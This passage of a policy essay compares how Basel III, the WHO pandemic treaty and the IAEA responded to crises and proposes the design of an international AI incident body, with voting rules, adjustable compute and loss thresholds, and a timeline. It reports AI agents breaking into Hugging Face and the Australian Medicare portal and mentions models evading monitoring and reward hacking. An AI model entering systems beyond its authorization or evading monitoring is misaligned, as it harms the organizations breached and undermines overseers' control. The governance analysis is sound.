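Members were supposed to apply the 2017 package from January 2023. According to the Basel Committee, around 80% of member jurisdictions had the new credit risk rules in effect by the end of September 2025, but only about 40% had the new rules on market risk, which cover losses from trading. About a third had put every revised standard into effect, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

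Counting jurisdictions equally overstates progress, because the laggards include some of the largest banking systems. Britain plans to apply the package from January 2027. In the United States, a 2023 draft would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20%. After heavy lobbying, regulators proposed a version in March 2026 that would cut them by about 5%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve expects to approve final rules this month. The United States may therefore complete Basel III with a rule that lowers capital requirements, and the Committee is not due to assess US rules until 2027 and 2029.

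The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that countries had made the most progress on the recommendations they agreed soon after the crash, and suggested that the crisis, then still recent, may have motivated them. Countries have also had more time to carry out those recommendations, so this comparison proves little by itself. The American record helps separate the two explanations. The United States adopted its main capital rules from the 2010 package within three years, in 2013, but has had nine years for the 2017 package and still has not finished. Fading urgency probably explains part of the delay, though the later rules are also more complicated and banks had time to organize against them.

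It is hard to say how much safer the rules have made banks. The FSB says the rules helped prevent a worse crisis when several banks failed in 2023, but it is judging its own programme. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the American banks that failed, was exempt from a Basel rule on holding enough cash-like assets. Credit Suisse failed that March even though it met its capital requirements. A later FSB peer review found that fewer than half of jurisdictions had adequate emergency funding for failing banks, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*.

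In October 2026 a final review attributed most of the delays to differences in national law, markets and political capacity, although the FSB had sometimes worsened the delays by ignoring those differences. Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026) reports that, for new risks, the review advised agreeing on general principles first and adding detailed requirements as understanding improves.

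The FSB has followed roughly that approach with AI. It put 12 voluntary practices for financial firms out for consultation in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, and published the final version on 15 October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that by then the FSB had dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like people. The FSB finished quickly, in four months, and needed no new mandate or staff. But the practices address banks and other firms that use AI, not the developers that train it.

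### Six years after COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) looked at least as well prepared in 2020 as the IAEA had been in 1986. It had thousands of staff, and the International Health Regulations already required governments to notify it within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. It declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020.

The WHO's members did not agree to negotiate a new treaty until December 2021. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, leaving the most contentious subject to an annex. The annex would require countries to quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return would give them a fair share of the vaccines and treatments companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global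 Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

Negotiators also missed the annex's May 2026 deadline and received another year. The main dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is over whether users can access genetic sequences anonymously. Developed countries want this, but developing countries object that nobody could then tell which company had used their data, or make it share the resulting vaccine. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the September round also ended without consensus and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, governments repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even then, the agreement will need 60 ratifications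 to enter into force.

Governments did better with the rules they already had. In June 2024 they amended the health regulations to add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The regulations use a form of tacit acceptance, so the changes took effect in September 2025 for every country except those that had rejected them or still had extra time to decide.

The United States rejected them. President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The order also ended American participation in the treaty talks. The WHO lost its largest donor, and the proposed exchange became less valuable because many leading drug companies are American. But the dispute over the annex is mainly between richer and poorer countries that are still in the talks, so the American withdrawal did not create it.

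### What preparation added

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | Earliest new rules | Harder follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA staff and voluntary guidelines on notification | Notification treaty in force after 6 months | Nuclear safety treaty in force after 10½ years |
| Financial crash, September 2008 | Basel Committee, its earlier standards and a smaller stability forum | First Basel III standards after 27 months | Full package still incomplete after 18 years |
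| COVID-19, January 2020 | WHO staff and health regulations | Amended regulations in force after 5 years and 8 months | Pandemic treaty not yet open for signature after almost 7 years |

In each case, governments moved faster where they could build on an existing text. At the IAEA, earlier preparation left little drafting to do. The bank regulators already had members, working groups and standards to correct, although those standards had let banks enter the crash with too little capital. The WHO's members could amend their existing regulations, but they had no draft deal on vaccines, the issue on which their interests conflicted most.

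Preparation alone did not persuade governments to accept binding rules, though. The IAEA was just as available after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when governments chose voluntary guidelines. That accident released little radiation and did not contaminate other countries. In 1986 governments accepted much of the same content as law, because they had seen from Chernobyl the harm that silence could do. Being voluntary did not make the 1985 guidelines a failure, since they were most useful in 1986, the year after the agency published them.

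These are only three crises, and they differ in far more than preparation. Two of them, the crash and COVID-19, are among the cases Chatham House uses to argue that agreement may need a crisis, so they are not independent support for that claim. We also hear less about bodies that prepared for a disaster that never happened, or whose drafts nobody used when one did.

The incident-reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice are probably AI's closest equivalent to the 1985 guidelines, but a version for use between countries would still need to specify which foreign governments to warn.

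## Design choices for an AI body that can keep up

A duty to warn other countries about AI incidents needs a body that can receive the warnings and act on them. The table compares the designs governments have tried so far. Its last four columns show how each design does on the four tests of relevance.

| Case | Decision rule | Members | Mandate | Legal link | Key actors inside | In time | Changed conduct | Used in a crisis |
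|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits and safety institutes | Each government signs or declines | The host's guests; about ten governments in the institute network | Each host decides | None | Usually | No | Partly, through company frameworks | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Panel writes its own text; Dialogue does not vote | 193 states | Civilian AI | None | Yes, though the US opposed the panel | Panel yes, Dialogue no | Not yet | Partly, through the panel's brief |
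| Geneva weapons talks | Consensus | 128 states | Autonomous weapons | A protocol, if states ever adopt one | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | Each state ratifies; amendments need every party | 21 signatories | AI and human rights | National law, once in force | Partly; China is absent | No | Not yet | No |
| US–China talks | Both must agree | 2 states | AI incidents, military AI | None | Yes | Agreement yes, working channel no | Not yet | Untested |
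| Ozone treaty | Two-thirds, with majorities of developed and developing countries | All UN members | Listed chemicals | Binding limits, trade bans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when new damage came to light |
| Shipping agency | Two-thirds, then silence counts as consent | Most shipping nations | Ship safety and pollution | Binding rules that ports enforce | Yes | Routine rules yes, climate rules no | Yes | Little evidence |
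| Nuclear agency | Board majority | About 180 states | Civilian nuclear energy | Treaties and inspections | Yes | Notification yes, reactor safety no | Yes | Yes, in 1986 |
| Bank regulators | Consensus | Authorities of the main economies | Bank safety | National regulators adopt the standards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, in 2008 |

These verdicts are rough, and someone else could fairly change a few of them.

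A forum's decision rule only partly explains how well it keeps up. Bank regulators and the Geneva weapons talks both work by consensus, but only the bank regulators have changed much. The regulators can themselves carry out much of what they agree on, while the diplomats in Geneva depend on instructions from their capitals.

The legal link is more closely associated with changed conduct. All four older bodies could pass a decision to someone able to enforce it, such as a customs officer or a bank supervisor, and none of the AI bodies can do that yet. The older bodies also had permanent staff or expert panels working between meetings. But they are well known partly because they achieved something, so this comparison probably overstates how much their shared features matter.

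No body in the table has imposed a burdensome rule on the United States or China against its will, and better design is unlikely to change that. Better design can still prevent months of delay and keep a forum from dropping its own plans.

### Voting rules and membership

In Geneva the same voting rule covered everything from the treaty mandate to the speaking order, so Russia could hold up meetings over procedure. An AI body could settle procedural questions by simple majority. But a simple majority could also cause delays, as one did in London by putting off the shipping vote for a year. The founding text should therefore let a majority postpone an item only once, for at most 60 days.

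Technical annexes would hold whatever goes out of date quickly, including the definition of a serious incident, the accepted tests and the threshold values. Members could change these by a two-thirds vote followed by tacit acceptance, with the change taking effect 60 days later for every government that had not objected. A government that objected could not block the change for the others. If the staff circulated a proposal 30 days before the vote, the process would take about three months. At the recent rate of progress, the best models would gain about 14 × 90/365 ≈ 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, compared with 16 points in the time an ozone adjustment takes. New core duties, such as a duty to accept inspectors, would still need each state's ratification.

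The United States would probably object that officials could slip large political decisions into an annex. It made a similar complaint about the shipping framework, which had some merit. A closed list of what an annex may contain, explicitly excluding fees, new duties and limits on training, would help. The body would lose the ability to use its fast procedure for anything as ambitious as the shipping framework, but without these exclusions the United States would be even less likely to join.

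Membership could be tiered by duty, with the countries that host frontier developers required to warn the rest. The host countries would take on extra work without extra votes, so they may ask what they gain. Their best reason to accept is that they could be victims too, since a Chinese AI agent could break into an American hospital's records as easily as an American one could break into a Chinese hospital's. That may be enough to get them to accept a duty to notify, which the American and Chinese governments have already accepted between themselves, but probably not anything that slows their companies down.

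Countries without developers would have smaller duties, such as keeping a contact on call and testing models in their own languages, but they would need a reason to perform them. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua. A country's access to such a pool could depend on meeting its duties.

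### Staff and the power to call a meeting

The ministers at Seoul planned proposals on dangerous AI abilities, but nobody had the job of writing them. A permanent technical staff would have that job. Sixty people at an average of £200,000 each would cost £12 million a year, about a quarter of what Britain spends on its own institute. A staff of that size would also place the body among the organizations that Debre and Dijkstra found much less likely to cease to exist.

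Access may be a bigger problem than money. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's development is accelerating. Anthropic let METR see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interview its researchers, but it redacted much of the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. International staff who answer to many governments, including China's, should expect less access than METR had. They could instead rely on evaluators whom a developer already trusts and check how those evaluators work. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and the staff could contact them.

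The staff also need the power to call a meeting after an incident or when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call for Control asked for such meetings but left the thresholds undefined. A workable clause would let the head of the staff, or any government affected by an incident, call a meeting within three days, with no vote on whether to hold it.

Rivals might abuse the power to call emergency sessions. China could demand one after every American mishap, and the United States could do the same to China. The staff should therefore check each request against a written minimum standard. Officials who test models should meet first, in private, before any ministers attend. Some countries would still use meetings for show, as they do at the Security Council, but this would do little harm if a meeting did not automatically lead to restrictions.

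### Licences, contracts and expiry dates

The Paris Call showed how easy it is to make a promise when no regulator or customer acts on it. Governments can attach consequences to such promises through their own contracts, licences for developers, or conditions for selling AI in their markets. Contracts are the easiest place to start because a government can often change what it buys without passing a new law.

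Some American states may soon have stronger powers to regulate AI. On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature agrees, an international body could ask California to order a shutdown even if the White House refused to act.

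The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create a federal shutdown power but permanently override state rules. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that one Commerce Department official would control enforcement, and that nobody else could act if that official were not interested. An international body should therefore avoid depending on a single enforcer and seek links with the EU, several states and as many national buyers as possible.

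Governments that depend on American models will hesitate to threaten their suppliers, and the shipping dispute showed that the United States may retaliate. A narrow penalty would be easier to impose. For example, a developer that missed a reporting deadline could be barred from new government contracts until it reported. Hospitals and ministries would keep the services they already had.

Rules also need expiry dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, which a committee setting thresholds in 2023 could not have known. Threshold values could lapse after 12 months, and the whole body could be reviewed every five years.

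But an expiry date can help whoever wants to prevent action, as it helped Russia in Geneva. What happens after expiry therefore matters as much as the date. When a threshold expires, the staff's latest proposal could apply for six months unless two-thirds of members rejected it, so a government could not remove a threshold by blocking its renewal. Emergency restrictions should instead end by default.

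### Why thresholds must be adjustable

California's current law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That threshold seemed reasonable when computing power was the best rough guide to ability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them much less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. A limit fixed at that figure would have missed those models.

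The disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest ones may still be above the line. A reader made that point in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, who called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Anthropic is not a special case either. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

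A fixed threshold has already left an incident unreported. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to require reporting under the law. McCandlish instead blames the law's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected regulators to raise it over time so that it covered only a few leading systems. Both positions make sense, because bigger data centres increase the computing that the largest models use, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a dangerous ability. Nobody can say which effect will matter more, so members need to be able to raise or lower the threshold.

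Lowering it once would not settle the matter. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability. A tenfold cut in the threshold would then last

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

before models with the original level of ability slipped under it again.

Another option is to measure pretraining loss instead of computing power. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular skills, so a lower loss means a better model. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a cap on pretraining loss until they can monitor and understand their models well enough, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's article answers this proposal using figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

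| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. This training happens after pretraining, so it can raise the model's ability without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan adds that a cap on pretraining alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores if the rewards are badly designed.

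Anthropic has an interest here, since a cap would bind it too, but the numbers support the point regardless. Kaplan wants to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. A threshold could also be based on how much of a company's research AI already runs. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports the company's own estimate, in which "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could easily reclassify its tasks, so an outsider would have to check the figure.

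Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 specialists in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The specialists widely agreed that computing power alone should not decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. They disagreed about how many thresholds there should be and how to justify them. The researchers did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are.

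Computing power should still be one of the criteria, because a regulator can know it before training starts. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. The simplest arrangement would cover any model that met at least one of three conditions: heavy use of computing power, a high score on agreed tests, or a failed test for a specific danger. A developer could then not avoid the rules just by staying below the computing threshold.

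According to thezvi, an early critic of the FRONTIER Act concluded that the bill was awful because a regulator could move its thresholds and so threaten freely downloadable models. A hostile official could do that, but the treaty could limit the damage by capping how far a threshold may move in one year and requiring the staff to publish their reasons. The treaty must still leave the regulator some power to widen rules, because a regulator without it would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

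### Three published designs

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is the fullest of these designs. It proposes a short treaty on goals, followed by protocols on particular problems, starting with safety. Models of negligible risk would face no shared rules. Those of manageable risk would need a national licence that meets common standards. More dangerous models could run only in a joint international laboratory, and the most dangerous would be banned until somebody found a way to make them safe.

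The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025) asks for less institution-building than Belfield's plan for an international agency with control over chip exports. Its more than 300 prominent supporters, including Pachocki, Bengio and Ressa, want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things AI must never do. The organizers do not insist on any particular line, but one of their examples is a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

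| Clause | CIGI framework convention | Red Lines call | Belfield's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | A core group, with all countries later | Willing states, or the UN General Assembly | Allies in the network of AI safety institutes |
| Experts | Scientific commission and standards agency | Independent technical body | International agency |
| What triggers duties | Assessed risk, in four tiers | Prohibited uses and behaviours | Computing power used in training |
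| How the trigger changes | Political council sets the tiers; scientists update each model's assessment | Scientists and diplomats define the lines | Threshold rises over time |
| Legal link | National licences under common standards | Treaty, national licences, audits and penalties | Certified national rules, with chip imports at stake |

The CIGI design handles changing technology best, because it separates the political choice of how much risk to accept from the assessment of how risky a given model is. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this to nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. When scientists disagree about an AI model, the council would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. This rule could be very strict. If estimates of a model's yearly risk of catastrophe ran from one in a million to one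 in a thousand, and the licensing limit were one in 10,000, no company could run that model on its own. The United States seems unlikely to accept that for its leading companies.

Red lines go out of date more slowly than computing-power thresholds, since a ban on unauthorized copying does not depend on how a developer trained the model. But regulators would need agreed tests to apply a red line such as the organizers' cyberattack example, which covers agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The organizers' deadline of the end of 2026 has been less useful. They suggested meeting it with a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them, but none of the general AI safety texts that governments had signed by early December does either. The ozone treaty's cuts took effect automatically on set dates, whereas missing this deadline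 has no automatic consequence.

Neither Cass-Beggs and colleagues nor the organizers of the Red Lines call specify a voting rule. Under the CIGI plan, one council would decide on risk tiers, amendments and enforcement. If it required consensus, a single government could block all three.

### The summer of 2026 with such a body

If a body with these clauses had existed in June 2026 and the United States had belonged to it, the procedure would have started on 16 July, when Hugging Face reported the break-in at its own company. OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but that would not have started the procedure because nobody noticed it at the time.

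| Step | Time limit | Date | How a great power could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Developer replies within 48 hours | 18 July | Order the company to stay silent |
| Classification | Staff decide within 3 days | 21 July | Withhold the agent's logs |
| Meeting | Within 3 days of classification | 24 July | Stay away, although the others can still meet |
| Temporary measure | Vote within 7 days of the meeting; lasts 30 days | 31 July to 30 August | Refuse to apply it at home |
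| Search for related incidents | Within 14 days of classification | 4 August | Block access to company records |
| Review | Within 60 days of classification | 19 September | Withhold evidence, or opt out of any new rule |

Forty-eight hours is short compared with California's usual 15 days. But the first message could be as brief as a nuclear notification, giving the time, the place and what seems to have happened. OpenAI took five days to confirm that its agents were responsible, so its reply on 18 July might have said only that it was still checking.

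The staff would classify the incident without asking any government. An agent had entered another organization's systems with no person directing the individual steps, which should count as serious under any sensible definition. At the meeting three days later, testing officials could agree to propose a temporary measure, such as requiring developers to cut live internet access for agents in cybersecurity training until an outside evaluator had checked their containment. Members would then vote, with two-thirds needed to pass it.

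The procedure is weakest here because only American authorities could make OpenAI comply directly. If the White House refused, the other members could put pressure on the company only through their contracts and markets, and a 30-day measure might end before a purchasing office had rewritten any contracts. If OpenAI cooperated anyway, it would be doing so voluntarily, as it can today.

The search for related incidents would probably have done more good. If a deadline had required OpenAI to finish its review of past incidents by 4 August and notify any victim within 48 hours, Australia would have known about the breach by 6 August, 49 days after it happened instead of 84. This assumes the search would have found the breach by then, which we can't know.

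A Chinese developer would be a harder case. Beijing could declare the incident a state secret before anyone reported it, and the procedure would then start only if a victim abroad noticed the intrusion and traced it.

### What speed would cost

A fast procedure will raise false alarms. Suppose developers send in 200 reports a year and 10 of them are serious. If the staff recognize nine of those ten but also escalate 5% of the other 190, they will call 18 or 19 meetings a year, or roughly one every three weeks, and about half will be needless. That would be tolerable for video calls between testing officials, but not for meetings of ministers or for measures that halted a company's work. A stricter filter would mean fewer meetings but would miss more cases like the Medicare breach, where the known damage looked small.

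Reports can leak, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that the full evidence would show other developers how to go faster and was also commercially sensitive. The body could reduce the danger by leaving logs with the developer or a national institute and sending staff to read them there. But fewer people could then check the staff's conclusions, and governments would have to trust a summary.

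Companies would also try to shape the rules, and sometimes they should, because they know most about how their systems fail. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier California legislation, now wants the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI describes these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would have been a clear improvement in July, but a lawyer could argue that the statistics and file names in the Medicare portal were not confidential enough to count. The staff should therefore write the first draft of any definition and publish the companies' comments on it.

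A company's influence does not always work in its own favour. McCandlish, for example, expects a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Hiring may be a subtler problem than lobbying, because so few people understand frontier models well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists one author who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. These moves may not have affected their advice. But staff who expect to work for developers later might be reluctant to offend them, so an AI body should require a waiting period before its staff can take such jobs, and pay them enough to make the wait bearable.

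The report also warns that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work. Expiry dates only partly solve this, because governments tend to renew temporary restrictions when nobody wants the blame for ending them. Members could allow one renewal and then require the full annex procedure. Even a mistaken 30-day measure could do harm. A hurried ban on cybersecurity agents in July could have taken away the model that Hugging Face was using to defend itself, so emergency measures should exempt people defending their own systems.
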